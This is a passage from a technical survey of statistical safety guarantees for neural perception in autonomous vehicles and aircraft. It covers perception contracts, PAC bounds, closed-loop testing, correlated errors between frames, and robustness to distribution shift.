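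One of these contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and points slightly towards it. Its main branch allows an angle error below 0.132 radians (7.6 degrees) if the angle error in radians and the distance error in metres add up to less than 0.163. Both limits apply only to errors that make the car steer away from the centre. Finding a contract takes about 95 seconds per cell, compared with five seconds for a circle. In cells where every training image was harmless, the contracts included nearly all of the images, while the circles included 95% on average and 64% in the worst cell.

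If the perception component meets the contract in every state the system reaches, the system is safe. This theorem requires neither error probabilities nor independence between frames. The contract also serves as a specification for the perception team, who can test a retrained network against it using labelled images, without a new proof or driving.

A contract can reveal faults that a test drive would miss. In one image, LaneNet classified a three-lane road as a two-lane road, so the car kept its heading instead of steering back. This did not break the invariant at low speed, but it would have at higher speed. A contract that covers a range of speeds rules out the estimate at every speed in that range.

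### How often real perception conformed

With the finest grid, over 90% of LaneNet's estimates fell inside the circle in several cells. Near the lane centre, where the car is safest, almost none did, because the invariant leaves no room for error there. Hsieh and colleagues therefore replaced it with the condition that $V$ stays below 1.27, which still keeps the car in its lane. From the centre, even full steering moves the car only 16 cm sideways and turns it by 5 degrees in one step, so no single estimate can break this condition. The empty cells at the centre disappeared. Conformance remained poor where the car is far from the centre and points outwards, which is where errors are dangerous. A robot that drives between rows of corn showed a similar pattern under the original kind of invariant.

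Astorga and colleagues relaxed their invariant in a similar way and tested the contracts on 800 simulated runs of 20 seconds. They report a "precision" of 99.9% in cells where all training images had been harmless, and 80% to 89% in the other cells. This is the share of estimates that the contract correctly classifies as harmless or harmful, not the share that conforms to the contract. Because the solver has checked that estimates inside the contract are harmless, a harmful estimate almost always falls outside it and counts as correctly classified, so even a very inaccurate network could score 100%.

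The conformance rate can only be lower than the precision. Even if it were 99.9%, about one in three runs of 400 frames would contain a violation if violations were independent.

Bad weather makes conformance much harder. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) simulated a car following another vehicle in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. All 54 runs were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine runs in clear weather were safe with real perception networks.

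The researchers then used a contract in reverse while the car was driving. (*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, from 2023, proposed a similar inverse contract.) A network predicts the set of true states that could lie behind an estimate, and the controller responds to the riskiest of them. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe and journeys only 2.8% longer on average. In the logs of the other 12 runs, the true state was outside the predicted set.

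On separate test data, the true state was inside the set 91.2% of the time. At that rate, most runs probably contained contract violations, which remove the guarantee, yet 42 of the 54 runs ended safely.

### A PAC bound on contract violations

Nobody can prove conformance for every possible image, so the PAC bound applies to the rate of violations. Hsieh and colleagues tested each cell with at least 300 images. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true conformance rate in any single cell is at most 0.062 below the observed rate, with 90% confidence. For the bound to hold in all 160 cells at once with the same confidence, the margin would be 0.11. If none of a cell's 300 images violates the contract, the exact binomial bound limits its violation rate to 0.8%, or to 2.4% if the 90% confidence has to cover all 160 cells at once.

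The violation rate replaces $\varepsilon$ in the simple bound $\beta + T\varepsilon$, and $\beta$ is zero because the proof covers every error within the contract. The bound therefore grows with the number of steps $T$ again. At a violation rate of 10%, it reaches 1 after ten steps, or one second, and guarantees nothing beyond that. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading conformance as a probability of safety, because they drew their test images uniformly from a range of states and conditions, and a real drive has a different mix.

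Counting complete runs with at least one violation would remove both problems. But anyone who records complete runs can also count the crashes. If the model of the car is correct, every crash requires a violation, so crashes never outnumber runs with violations. For the same runs, the direct bound on crashes is therefore at least as tight as the bound from the contract.

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) construct contracts in the reverse order. They first fit a set of estimates to the data to reach a chosen conformance rate, then check whether the system is safe with that set. If it isn't, they narrow the range of starting positions, light and weather until the proof succeeds or they find a counterexample. For an aircraft landing by camera, this identified a low sun as a possible danger. Li, Ji and colleagues later used contracts to find the conditions under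 which such a system remains stable.

A contract fitted to data in this way is itself a learned error model. Its PAC bound also needs fresh images, but the published algorithm uses the same sample to fit the contract and to compute the bound.

### Counting failed runs

In a test of the whole closed loop, each run counts as one sample. The binomial bound for failed images then applies to failed runs, without the factor $T$. If 149 independent runs of the lane-keeping car are all safe, then with 95% confidence the car is safe in at least 98% of such runs. At ten seconds per run, the test takes about 25 minutes of driving. The simple bound required about 30,000 independent images and a safety proof to give the same guarantee.

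The errors also occur in their natural order, including any clusters, and each run includes the car's response to them. Nobody has to assume that frames are independent, choose which variables the error depends on, or rely on an abstraction that could be wrong.

Statistical model checking automates this kind of test. A program generates runs, checks each one against a formal requirement and estimates how often the system meets it. The number of runs need not be fixed in advance. A sequential test compares two hypotheses after every run, such as failure rates of 0.1% and 1%, and stops when the data clearly favour one. With a 5% chance of error on either side, the test accepts the lower rate after 326 runs without a failure and rejects it if two failures occur within the first 185 runs. It therefore rejects a very bad system quickly, which saves time during development.

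The result is an average over whatever varied between the runs. Suppose one starting position in 500 always leads to a crash. More than half the time, 299 runs would not include that position, and the resulting 1% bound would still be correct. A worst-case proof would have found the position if its model of perception errors was right.

Most developers also run such tests in a simulator, because real crashes are expensive. A simulator has to generate the camera images, so the test still depends on a form of the sensor model it was supposed to avoid. The argument that errors occur as they do in reality holds fully only for real drives.

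### A taxiing test with 126 runs

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) provides a toolbox for sampling-based tests and applies it to TaxiNet, the network that keeps an aircraft on the centre line. A simulated Cessna starts 5 metres from the line, at an angle of 10 degrees, and taxis for 100 metres while random noise disturbs every pixel of the camera image. The researchers test whether the aircraft is then within 1 metre of the line with a probability of at least 0.9, and they want 99.9% confidence in the result.

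The toolbox measures how far each run ends outside the permitted strip, with negative values for runs that end inside it. The largest value is the distance by which each side of the strip must move outward to contain all the runs. A formula from the scenario approach gives 126 as the number of runs needed. The aircraft did not meet the requirement, and the strip had to be widened by 1.25 metres on each side. The guarantee is therefore that at least 90% of runs end within 2.25 metres of the line.

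This formula requires more runs than necessary. Because the test adjusts only one number, the inspector's reasoning applies, and $0.9^N \le 0.001$ holds from $N = 66$ runs onward. With 126 runs, the researchers could have claimed almost 95% instead of 90%.

They also used the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error of an entire observed distribution. For a tolerance of 0.1 it requires 381 runs, which took two hours, and it gave a smaller enlargement of 0.9 metres. However, the toolbox sets the width to contain 90% of the observed runs and does not subtract the tolerance, so the guarantee for this narrower strip is only 80%.

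All the runs started from the same position, and only the pixel noise varied randomly. Another starting angle, a cloud or a wet runway would need a new test. Including these conditions in the original test would have required no more runs, but someone would have had to decide how often each occurs.

### One set of runs for many requirements

The method in *pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) reduces the need to repeat tests. It uses requirements written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. A run's margin for a requirement is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if not. The researchers use 1,500 runs to compute an ellipsoid of likely states for each time step, and another 1,500 to bound the share of runs that ever leave the ellipsoids. For any requirement, an optimiser then computes limits on the margin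 inside the ellipsoids. Every run that stays inside has a margin within these limits, so the same PAC bound holds for all requirements.

In the first study, a simulated quadrotor has to stay below 1.5 metres, remain above 0.85 metres after the first second, and never move fast and rotate fast at the same time. The lowest margin was positive, so the drone meets the requirement in at least 90.9% of runs, with confidence $1-10^{-9}$. The bound computed directly from the margins of the runs was 97.8%. The direct calculation took 6.6 seconds instead of 0.4, mostly because it generated new runs.

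The loss from the ellipsoids is larger than these two figures suggest. In 150,000 further runs, the margin always stayed within the computed limits, which would bound the failure rate at about 0.014% at the same confidence. The ellipsoid method counts every run that leaves an ellipsoid as a possible failure, even if the drone never breaks the requirement.

Engineers who keep complete recordings can use the direct method to check several requirements on the same runs, if they choose the requirements before looking at the data and divide $\delta$ among them. For these engineers, Krasowski and colleagues' argument that the method needs new samples whenever the requirement changes is too strict. The ellipsoids have a clearer advantage when the requirement changes constantly.

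In the second study, a ship has to recognise that another vessel is approaching head-on, a condition that depends on the current positions of both ships. The researchers compute the ellipsoids for the other vessel once, then shift and rotate them to its current position. The ellipsoids contain at least 95.9% of its movements, and each check takes 82 milliseconds.

Neither study includes a camera or a perception network. The method could treat these components as part of the black box, but then any change to the network or the controller would require new runs.

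### When a learned error model is worth its assumptions

The methods differ most in what engineers have to redo after a change:

| Change | Perception contract | Whole-system test | Learned error model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network | Test it against the same contract | New runs | New error data |
| New controller | New contract, often the same images | New runs | New proof, and the same data if errors depend only on the modelled state |
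| New requirement | New contract, same images | Stored runs, within limits | New proof, same data |
| New starting positions | Nothing, if the invariant covers them | New runs | New proof, and new data for unfamiliar states |

For a finished system in fixed conditions, testing the whole system is usually the best option if a failure rate of around 1% is acceptable and many runs are practical. A contract is better when the controller tolerates much larger errors than the network normally makes. The proof then covers every sequence of errors within the contract, and violations are rare enough for a useful bound.

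A learned error model is most useful when single errors violate any reasonable contract but seldom matter. For example, the emergency brake that misses a stopped car in 5% of frames would immediately violate a contract that forbids misses. With a thousand images in the relevant cell, the model checker put an upper bound of 0.00044 on the probability of three misses in a row. A direct test would need about 6,800 crash-free runs to support the same bound.

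This saving depends on misses in successive frames being independent. If they cluster, the true crash rate could be near 5%. Sixty runs of the whole system would then have a 95% chance of including at least one crash, so a direct test far too small to establish the low figure can still reveal that the model is badly wrong.

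## Whether recorded errors match errors in operation

A PAC bound on a detector's miss rate covers new frames only if they are sampled in the same way as the frames in the dataset. A moving car's camera captures frames in sequence, many in the same weather, and from positions that depend on the controller's earlier actions. A bound that is correct for the dataset can therefore fail in the closed loop, even if the roads, the weather and the network are the same as during recording.

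### Misses that come together

Suppose that half of all runs take place in fog, where the detector misses the obstacle in 20% of frames, independently from frame to frame. The other half take place in clear air, where it misses nothing. The average miss rate is 0.1. A model that treats all frames as independent gives a probability of $0.1^3 = 0.001$ that three particular frames in a row are all misses. The true probability is

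$$0.5 \times 0.2^3 + 0.5 \times 0^3 = 0.004 .$$

A tight confidence interval does not help, because the error comes from cubing an average. With enough runs, engineers might get an interval from 0.09 to 0.11, which correctly contains the average of 0.1. But cubing its upper end gives a probability of only 0.0013 for three misses in a row, and the interval would have to reach 0.159 to cover the true value of about 0.004. For five misses in a row, the model underestimates the probability by a factor of 16.

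When errors cluster, the risk is higher than the independent model predicts if an accident takes several errors close together, but lower if one error is enough. For example, if any single miss in a run of 100 frames caused an accident, the model would predict an accident in practically every run, but only the foggy half of the runs would have one.

*The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception components, deals with the same mismatch. The hazards it considers come from sequences of errors, while the perception component processes one frame at a time. For example, if the component repeatedly misplaces an oncoming vehicle, the car may misjudge its speed and turn left in front of it. The argument therefore needs a "linking expression", a formula that bounds the probability of the sequence using the probabilities of single-frame errors. This formula can differ between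 conditions. In the fog example, cubing the miss rate is correct within fog and within clear air, but not for the mixture.

Repeated measurements have the same weakness. The TaxiNet filter rejected 18% of images, so if rejections were independent, three in a row would happen in about 0.6% of cases. But a picture taken a moment later shows the same taxiway in the same light, so if the light caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the next one too.

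### How many samples a recording contains

Dependence also affects the confidence interval. Cleaveland and colleagues recorded 181,000 frames in CARLA over 500 runs, with 362 frames per run spaced about 58 cm apart. If all frames within a run were perfectly correlated, the recording would count as only 500 independent samples. For a failure that never occurred, the 95% bound of $3/n$ would then be 0.006 instead of about 0.00002.

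Perfect correlation is an extreme case, and it cannot hold for this detector, whose results change as the car gets closer. But weak correlation is enough to do damage. If each run has $m$ frames and $\rho$ is the correlation between two frames of the same run, the average of $n$ frames is about as accurate as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.01$, the 181,000 frames are worth about 39,000. The fog example has $\rho = 0.11$, which would reduce them to about 4,400. (The formula describes how much an average varies, so it is a guide to the loss and not a PAC bound.)

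Dividing the data by distance limits the problem. A cell 5 metres long contains eight or nine frames from each run, about 4,300 in all. With 42 such cells, $\delta = 0.05$ and a detection rate near one half, the Clopper-Pearson interval extends about 0.025 on each side if every frame counts as independent, and about 0.073 if each run counts only once.

Engineers can make the interval valid by keeping one randomly chosen frame per run in each cell. The frames in a cell then come from different runs, and the union bound over cells holds whether or not the cells are independent. This makes the interval three times as wide. The model checker would still multiply the miss rates of successive frames, so the error in the fog example would remain.

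### States that depend on the controller

The average failure rate over a dataset can also understate the rate in operation if the system spends much of its time where the network fails often. Suppose 95% of the test images show the middle of the lane, where the network fails on 0.1% of images, and 5% show the edge, where it fails on 10%. The overall failure rate is about 0.6%. If the controller spends half its time near the edge, the network would fail on about 5% of images.

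*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) uses such averages to estimate a car's collision rate, multiplying the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a situation where an error would cause a collision. Using recordings of human drivers on German motorways, it concludes that a mean of a million hours between collisions requires an error rate below $10^{-5}$. The multiplication is valid only if errors are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere. If 10% of driving were dangerous and errors were five times as common there, the product would be too low by a factor of about 3.6. The paper partly addresses this by using separate rates for each speed range, but it still assumes that errors are independent of danger within each range. An automated car may also get into dangerous situations more or less often than the human drivers did.

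Sampling every cell separately removes the effect of how often the system visits each one. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* does this for a simulated racing car, with 1,000 test scans for every state in every type of track segment. In the resulting model, risk depends strongly on the route. The car fails with a probability of up to 0.338 on a track of four left turns, and up to 0.514 on a track of one right turn, two straights and a final left turn, although the error rates in each state are the same. The figure is only 0.069 for four right turns and zero for four straights, so most of the danger on the mixed track must come from the final left turn. The car probably enters that turn from a worse position than it would at the start of a track.

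Sampling by cell does not control where the system is within a cell, so Cleaveland and colleagues widen their intervals. It also does not control any variable that the cells do not record, and a controller can change the distribution of those variables.

In the fog example, every run recorded at constant speed reaches the point 20 metres from the obstacle, and half of these runs are in fog, so the miss rate there is 0.1. With an emergency brake, a car still at full speed at 20 metres has missed the obstacle in every frame since braking became due. Only fog causes misses, so every such car is in fog, and its miss rate is 0.2. Scarbro and Mangal's point that a new controller leaves the error probabilities in each state unchanged therefore holds only if the state includes every lasting condition that affects perception.

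The CARLA study tested a change of controller, from a constant 6 metres per second to braking from 20, and its predicted range contained the measured crash rate. But a single crash rate can match a prediction because errors cancel out. At the same frame rate, frames are about 1.9 metres apart at 20 metres per second, compared with 0.58 at 6. If a confusing background causes misses along a 1.5-metre stretch of road, the slow car has two or three misses in a row there and the fast car has at most one. Misses caused by fog stay clustered even when the car drives faster. The dependence between misses measured at one speed may therefore not hold at another.

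### A separate error model for each condition

The most direct remedy for a lasting condition is to measure errors separately in each one. TaxiNet read the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification* builds a model for each kind of light and combines them in blocks of 20 steps. It also builds a pooled model, in which the light changes at random at every step, with bright and dark steps as common as in the dataset. The table gives the highest probability that the plane leaves the taxiway or turns too far within 40 steps, if it starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9:

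| Light | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled model's failure probability of 0.307 is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for the dark, but it may be nearly right as an average over all runs. The accuracy figures imply that about 57% of the images were dark. If 57% of runs were also dark, and the light stayed the same throughout each run, the average failure probability would be at most about 0.33.

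So the fourfold error in the fog example is not typical of every system. In the dark, TaxiNet makes so many errors that the plane often fails however they are arranged. The arrangement should matter much more in a good system, the kind developers would want to certify, because an accident there requires several rare errors in a row.

If the order of bright and dark periods is unknown, the method can cover every order. Provided the plane starts from a suitable range of positions, the probability of failure over $k$ blocks is at most $1-(1-0.306)^k$. This bound is valid, but it is 0.52 for two blocks and 0.84 for five, which makes it nearly useless for this network.

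The calculation treats the observed rates as exact. A PAC bound would need a confidence interval for every state, output and lighting condition, each estimated from only part of the data. Engineers would also have to know in advance which conditions matter. Separating bright images from dark ones does not account for a dirty lens, which may still make errors in neighbouring frames dependent.

### Error models with memory

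An error model can make the probability of a miss depend on earlier results. In the simplest such model, a two-state Markov chain, it depends on whether the detector missed the obstacle in the previous frame. The chain can have the same overall miss rate as an independent model but longer runs of consecutive misses.

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni and colleagues (2020) replaced the sensors and perception of Apollo, an open-source driving system, with such chains in a simulator. The car had to follow another vehicle to a red light. The researchers varied the detection rate (the share of time in which the car detected the vehicle) and the average time before detection switched on or off, with at least 30 runs per setting. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps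 in detection had a much larger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if each gap was short.

In another of their tests, a pedestrian crossed the road. The detector found her in every frame, but the tracking software sometimes treated her as a new object, and the car became less safe the more often this happened. When the probability of losing track approached one half, the software could not estimate her speed, so it did not predict that she would step into the car's path and did not brake. Frequent short interruptions, which were fairly harmless when the car was following another vehicle, were therefore dangerous with a pedestrian. An error model can show this only if it includes tracking errors as well as missed detections.

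Piazzoni and colleagues made up their error models by hand, so their experiments show that gap length can matter but don't measure how long a real detector's gaps last. They also found that errors in the pedestrian's position had little effect on safety, but these errors were independent from frame to frame, and a constant offset might have been more harmful.

Learning the memory from data takes more runs. In the fog example, misses occur only in fog, so the probability of another miss after the first is 0.2, and a two-state chain gives the correct probability of three misses in a row, $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.004$. But suppose engineers estimate both rates from 500 runs, using one pair of successive frames from each. They would expect a miss in the first frame of 50 runs, and a second miss in 10 of those. The upper ends of the two 95% intervals are then about 0.13 and 0.34, which gives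 a bound of about 0.015 on three misses in a row. This bound is valid, though nearly four times the true value. With the same 500 runs, the independent model gives a bound of 0.0022, which is below the true value.

A memory of one frame is also too short to model errors in fog. The probability of a miss, then a detection, then another miss is $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.016$. The chain gives 0.007, because its prediction after a detection doesn't use the earlier miss, which is evidence of fog. A better model would set the weather to fog or clear air at the start of each run and keep it fixed. Engineers can build this model from labelled weather data. They can also estimate the weather from the pattern of errors, but that requires further assumptions.

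### Whole runs and dependent frames

Geng and colleagues treat each run as one sample, so they don't need to model the dependence within a run. Recording the runs with the final controller addresses the difference between the states visited in the recordings and those visited in operation. In their tests on new runs, the limits held at about the stated rate or higher, which is the most direct evidence for any of these remedies.

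The guarantee still averages over hidden conditions. If half of all runs are in fog and 5% of all runs may exceed the limits, that 5% could all be foggy runs, so one foggy run in ten could exceed the limits. The data are also no longer valid when the controller changes, because a new controller may often enter regions that no recorded run visited, where the limit taken from a neighbouring region would be a poor guess.

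Some statistical bounds also allow dependent data, and they apply to single frames if the dependence between frames fades quickly enough. For a two-state chain with a miss rate of 0.1 and gaps in detection that last ten frames on average, about 17 frames give as much information about the miss rate as one independent frame. These bounds require a limit on how long the dependence lasts. If fog covers a whole run, the dependence lasts as long as the run, so recording more frames of that run would not help. Cleaveland and colleagues do not use such a bound, and they compute their intervals from counts of single frames.

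### Experiments that would measure the gaps

Engineers could test for dependence with recordings they already have, by counting the misses in each run. If frames were independent in the fog example, a run of 100 frames would have about ten misses, with a standard deviation of three. The runs in the example would instead have about twenty misses or none, and ten runs would be enough to show the difference. For a real detector, engineers would have to compare runs separately at each distance, since all runs have more misses far from the obstacle. Cleaveland and colleagues report detection rates by distance, which do not show how much the runs differ.

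To find out whether dependence between frames affects safety, engineers could replay the recorded detections to a simulated braking car, first in their original order and then with detections at the same distance swapped at random between runs. Swapping keeps the detection rate at each distance the same but breaks the dependence between frames, so any clear change in the crash rate would come from that dependence. Repeating the test with swaps only between runs in the same weather would show how much of the effect engineers could remove by using a separate model for each kind of weather.

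Measuring the controller's effect requires new runs. Engineers would record one set at constant speed and another with the emergency brake active, in the same mix of weather, and compare both the detection rates at each distance and the crash rates. They should choose a starting speed at which crashes are rare, unlike in the CARLA test. If an independent model predicts a crash in 0.1% of runs and the true figure is 0.4%, 5,000 runs would contain about 20 crashes instead of the predicted 5. Rejecting the model if there are more than ten crashes would be the right decision about 99% of the time if the true rate is 0.4%, and would avoid wrongly rejecting it about 99% of the time if the true rate is 0.1%.

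## Guarantees when conditions change by a limited amount

A proof can also fail because the vehicle's surroundings differ from those in the model. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) documents this for the tenth-scale racing car that crashed in a real hallway while running verified controllers. The car reaches about 2.4 metres per second, and a neural network turns LiDAR distances into a steering angle ten times a second. The researchers trained twelve networks that use 21 distances each. For each network, they tried to prove with Verisig that the car never comes within 30 cm of a wall during a seven-second run with one corner, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range. Verisig completed the proof for seven networks, ran out of time on four and crashed on one.

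The LiDAR model in the proof calculates each distance from the car's position, its heading and the location of the walls. The real hallway had the same dimensions, but some surfaces deflected the rays, so parts of a wall looked like open space. Each network drove ten runs with most of these surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered:

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
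|---|---|---|
| Seven with a completed proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five without one | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

When the surfaces were covered, the networks without a proof did just as well as the verified ones, so the counts don't really support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification correlates strongly with safe driving in that setting. With the surfaces uncovered, one verified network crashed in all ten runs and another in eight, while the other five crashed once each. The only hint of this difference was that Verisig had to split the starting range into pieces of 0.2 cm to verify the two networks that crashed most, compared with 0.5 cm for the other five.

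### Two worlds with the same data

More data from the original conditions would not have helped. Suppose engineers record a detector only in clear weather. They can't tell from the recordings whether it misses 1% of obstacles in fog or all of them, because if everything else is the same, any set of clear-weather recordings is equally likely in both cases.

Suppose a method uses these recordings to compute an upper bound on the miss rate in fog, and the bound is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$ in both worlds. In the second world, the bound must equal 1 with at least that probability. The recordings have the same distribution in the first world, so the bound equals 1 with the same probability there, even though the detector works well. The method therefore cannot give a useful guarantee about fog in either world, however large the dataset is.

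A useful guarantee needs an assumption that links conditions in the recordings to those in operation. It might, for example, limit how much fog can change an image or how often fog occurs. If at most 2% of runs are foggy, fog can add at most two percentage points to the share of unsafe runs, even if the detector misses every object in fog.

### Total variation over a run and over a step

The total variation distance generalises the limit on foggy runs. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and for densities $p$ and $q$ it equals $\frac12\int|p-q|$. Let $\eta$ be the distance between the distribution of whole runs in the data and in operation. An unsafe run is an event, so

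$$\Pr_{\text{operation}}(\text{unsafe}) \le \Pr_{\text{data}}(\text{unsafe}) + \eta .$$

A guarantee of $1-\beta$ thus becomes $1-\beta-\eta$. Nobody has to know what changed or how the system reacts to it.

Engineers may find it easier to limit the change at a single step. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far in a run, the distribution of the next perception output is within 0.001 of the recorded one. Two cars, one in each set of conditions, can then receive the same output with probability at least 0.999 at each step, and they drive identically until their outputs first differ. The probability that the outputs differ within 100 steps is at most $1-0.999^{100} \approx 0.095$. A change of a tenth of a percentage point per step can therefore lower the guaranteed probability by almost ten percentage points.

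The limit has to hold for every possible history of the run. In the earlier fog example, the distance between the real frames and the independent model is zero for any single frame, but three misses in a row are four times as likely as the model predicts. For lasting conditions like fog, it is better to limit the distance between whole runs. If one run in a thousand is foggy and the rest are unchanged, $\eta$ is at most 0.001, regardless of the number of steps.

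Adding $\eta$ raises the bound most, proportionally, when the original guarantee is very strong. If the data support an accident probability of one in a million, a distance of 0.001 raises the bound about a thousandfold. This increase is unavoidable under this assumption alone, because the extra 0.1% of runs could all end in accidents.

### Robust conformal prediction

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, extended conformal prediction to an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution within a stated distance of the one that produced the data. They measure distance by an f-divergence,

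$$D_f(Q,P) = \int f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right) dP ,$$

where $P$ is the distribution of the data, $Q$ is the distribution in operation and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. The function $f(z)=\frac12|z-1|$ gives total variation, and $f(z)=z\ln z$ gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Suppose a limit covers a share $b$ of errors in the data and a share $z$ in operation. Sorting errors into those within the limit and those above it cannot increase the divergence between the two distributions. The lowest possible coverage in operation is therefore

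$$g(b) = \min\Big\{z\in[0,1] : b\, f\!\Big(\frac{z}{b}\Big) + (1-b)\, f\!\Big(\frac{1-z}{1-b}\Big) \le \eta\Big\} .$$

Engineers look for the smallest $b$ with $g(b)\ge 1-\varepsilon$ and set the limit to reach that coverage in the data. For total variation, $g(b)=b-\eta$ (or zero if this is negative), so the data coverage has to be $1-\varepsilon+\eta$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, this gives:

| Distance $\eta$ | Coverage needed in the data | Position among 1,000 sorted errors | Fewest runs for a finite limit |
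|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 951st | 19 |
| 0.02 | 97% | 971st | 33 |
| 0.04 | 99% | 991st | 99 |
| 0.05 | 100% | none | none |

Once the distance $\eta$ reaches the permitted failure probability $\varepsilon$, no amount of data gives a finite limit. These guarantees hold on average. For a PAC bound, engineers can replace $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon-\eta$ in the binomial sum for held-out errors. With $\eta=0.02$ and 95% confidence, the PAC limit is the 980th error, compared with the 971st for the averaged guarantee.

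The Kullback-Leibler divergence permits a finite limit at any radius because it is infinite if anything happens in operation that had zero probability in the data. Engineers who choose it therefore assume that nothing entirely new will occur, an assumption that failed when the racing car's simulated LiDAR had no reflections. With a radius of 0.05, the data coverage has to be about 99.2%, and 123 runs are enough. This radius is not comparable with a total variation distance of 0.05.

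### Experiments with a known shift

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) uses the method to monitor a system while it runs. A network predicts the rest of the run, and a formula in signal temporal logic turns the prediction into a safety margin. The score for conformal prediction is the predicted margin minus the true one. If the predicted margin exceeds the robust limit, the run meets its requirement with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

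The researchers tested this on the simulated altitude of an F-16 and on a simulated robot arm that moves a box past a human inspector. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, added a swarm of drones that fly between obstacles. All these tests used a target coverage of 80%. For the method that works directly with the margin, the correction moves the limit as follows:

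| System | Change after calibration | Estimated $\eta$ | Ordinary position | Robust position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | Standard deviation of the noise rises from 3 to 3.5 feet | 0.142 | 1,601st of 2,000 | 1,885th |
| Robot arm | Range of box positions moves by 1 cm along each axis | 0.051 | 1,201st of 1,500 | 1,278th |
| One drone of five | Reference speed falls from 6 to 5.9 | 0.172 | 401st of 500 | 487th |

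For the F-16, only the robust limit reached 80% coverage in the shifted runs. For the drone, the robust limit typically covered more than 80%. The ordinary limit again fell short of 80% when the requirement included communication within the swarm. The correction worked when the researchers supplied a suitable $\eta$.

A second method bounds every condition in the formula at every time step, so an operator can see which condition is at risk. It is more conservative, and for the F-16 it reached 80% coverage even without the correction. High coverage in a shifted test therefore does not prove that the chosen radius was right, because it can come from looseness elsewhere in the method.

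In the drone example, a speed reduction of less than 2% uses up 0.172 of the permitted failure probability of 0.2. A 95% target would permit only 0.05, so the same shift would leave no guarantee.

The distances in the table are between the distributions of scores. Distances between whole runs can be much larger, because a run contains many details that do not affect the score. For the F-16, where the noise is independent at each of 106 time steps, the distance between whole runs is about 0.74, which is too large for the method to guarantee even 80%. Using the score makes the method practical, but the distance then depends on the predictor and the requirement, so engineers have to estimate it again when either changes.

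The same correction works in reachability analysis. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) train a network on simulated runs to predict a whole run from its starting state. They use a verifier to compute the set of all runs that the network can predict, then enlarge this set by a robust limit on the prediction error. The enlarged set contains a real run with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if the distribution of real runs is within the chosen distance of the distribution of simulated runs.

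An earlier version of Hashemi and colleagues' approach set a separate limit for each number in the state at each time step. For four numbers, 100 steps and $\varepsilon=0.05$, each limit would have a failure probability of 0.000125, and a total variation distance above that value would make the limits infinite. The newer version uses one score for the whole run, so its limit stays finite for distances up to almost 0.05. Ordinary training reduces the average squared error, but Hashemi and colleagues train the network to reduce its rare large errors because those determine the limit.

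### Small changes everywhere

Total variation distance measures how much probability moves, but not how far. Suppose a noiseless LiDAR starts reporting every distance 1 mm too long. Each new reading differs from the old one, so the total variation distance is 1 and the guarantee is lost, even though the car would drive almost exactly as before.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance one must move probability mass to turn one distribution into the other. For the biased LiDAR, it is 1 mm. If 1% of readings jump by 4 metres because of a reflection, the Wasserstein distance is 4 cm, while the total variation distance is only 0.01. Total variation distance therefore suits rare but drastic changes, and Wasserstein distance suits frequent small ones.

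To get a safety bound from a Wasserstein distance $r$, one can use the fact that at most a share $r/s$ of the probability can move farther than $s$. Hence

$$\Pr_{\text{operation}}(\text{unsafe}) \le \Pr_{\text{data}}(\text{within } s \text{ of unsafe}) + \frac{r}{s} .$$

If the recorded cars never come within 20 cm of the lane edge and $r$ is 1 cm, at most 5% of the cars in operation cross it at that moment.

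In a stochastic abstraction, a finite-state model of the system's random motion, engineers can give each cell an ambiguity set of distributions for the next state. The model checker then uses the worst distribution in the set at every step. This resembles an interval Markov decision process, but in an interval model the checker can move 3% of the probability to a distant cell as easily as to a neighbouring one. A Wasserstein set allows less probability to move the farther it goes, which often gives tighter bounds. But the checker then has to solve a small optimisation problem for each cell, whereas for an interval model it only has to sort the successors.

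A stable controller also limits how much Wasserstein distances accumulate. A constant extra perception error of 1 cm moves the toy lane-keeper by 0.5 cm after one step, 0.75 cm after two, and never more than 1 cm. By contrast, a total variation distance of 0.001 per step can accumulate to 0.095 over 100 steps, even with this controller.

These advantages shrink when the distance applies to images. A tiny change in the pixels may cause a large change in a perception network's output, so the engineers also need a limit on the network's sensitivity. The radius must also cover the error from estimating a distribution with finitely many samples. In six dimensions, halving that error takes roughly 64 times as many samples, and an image has hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

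### Known changes in the mix

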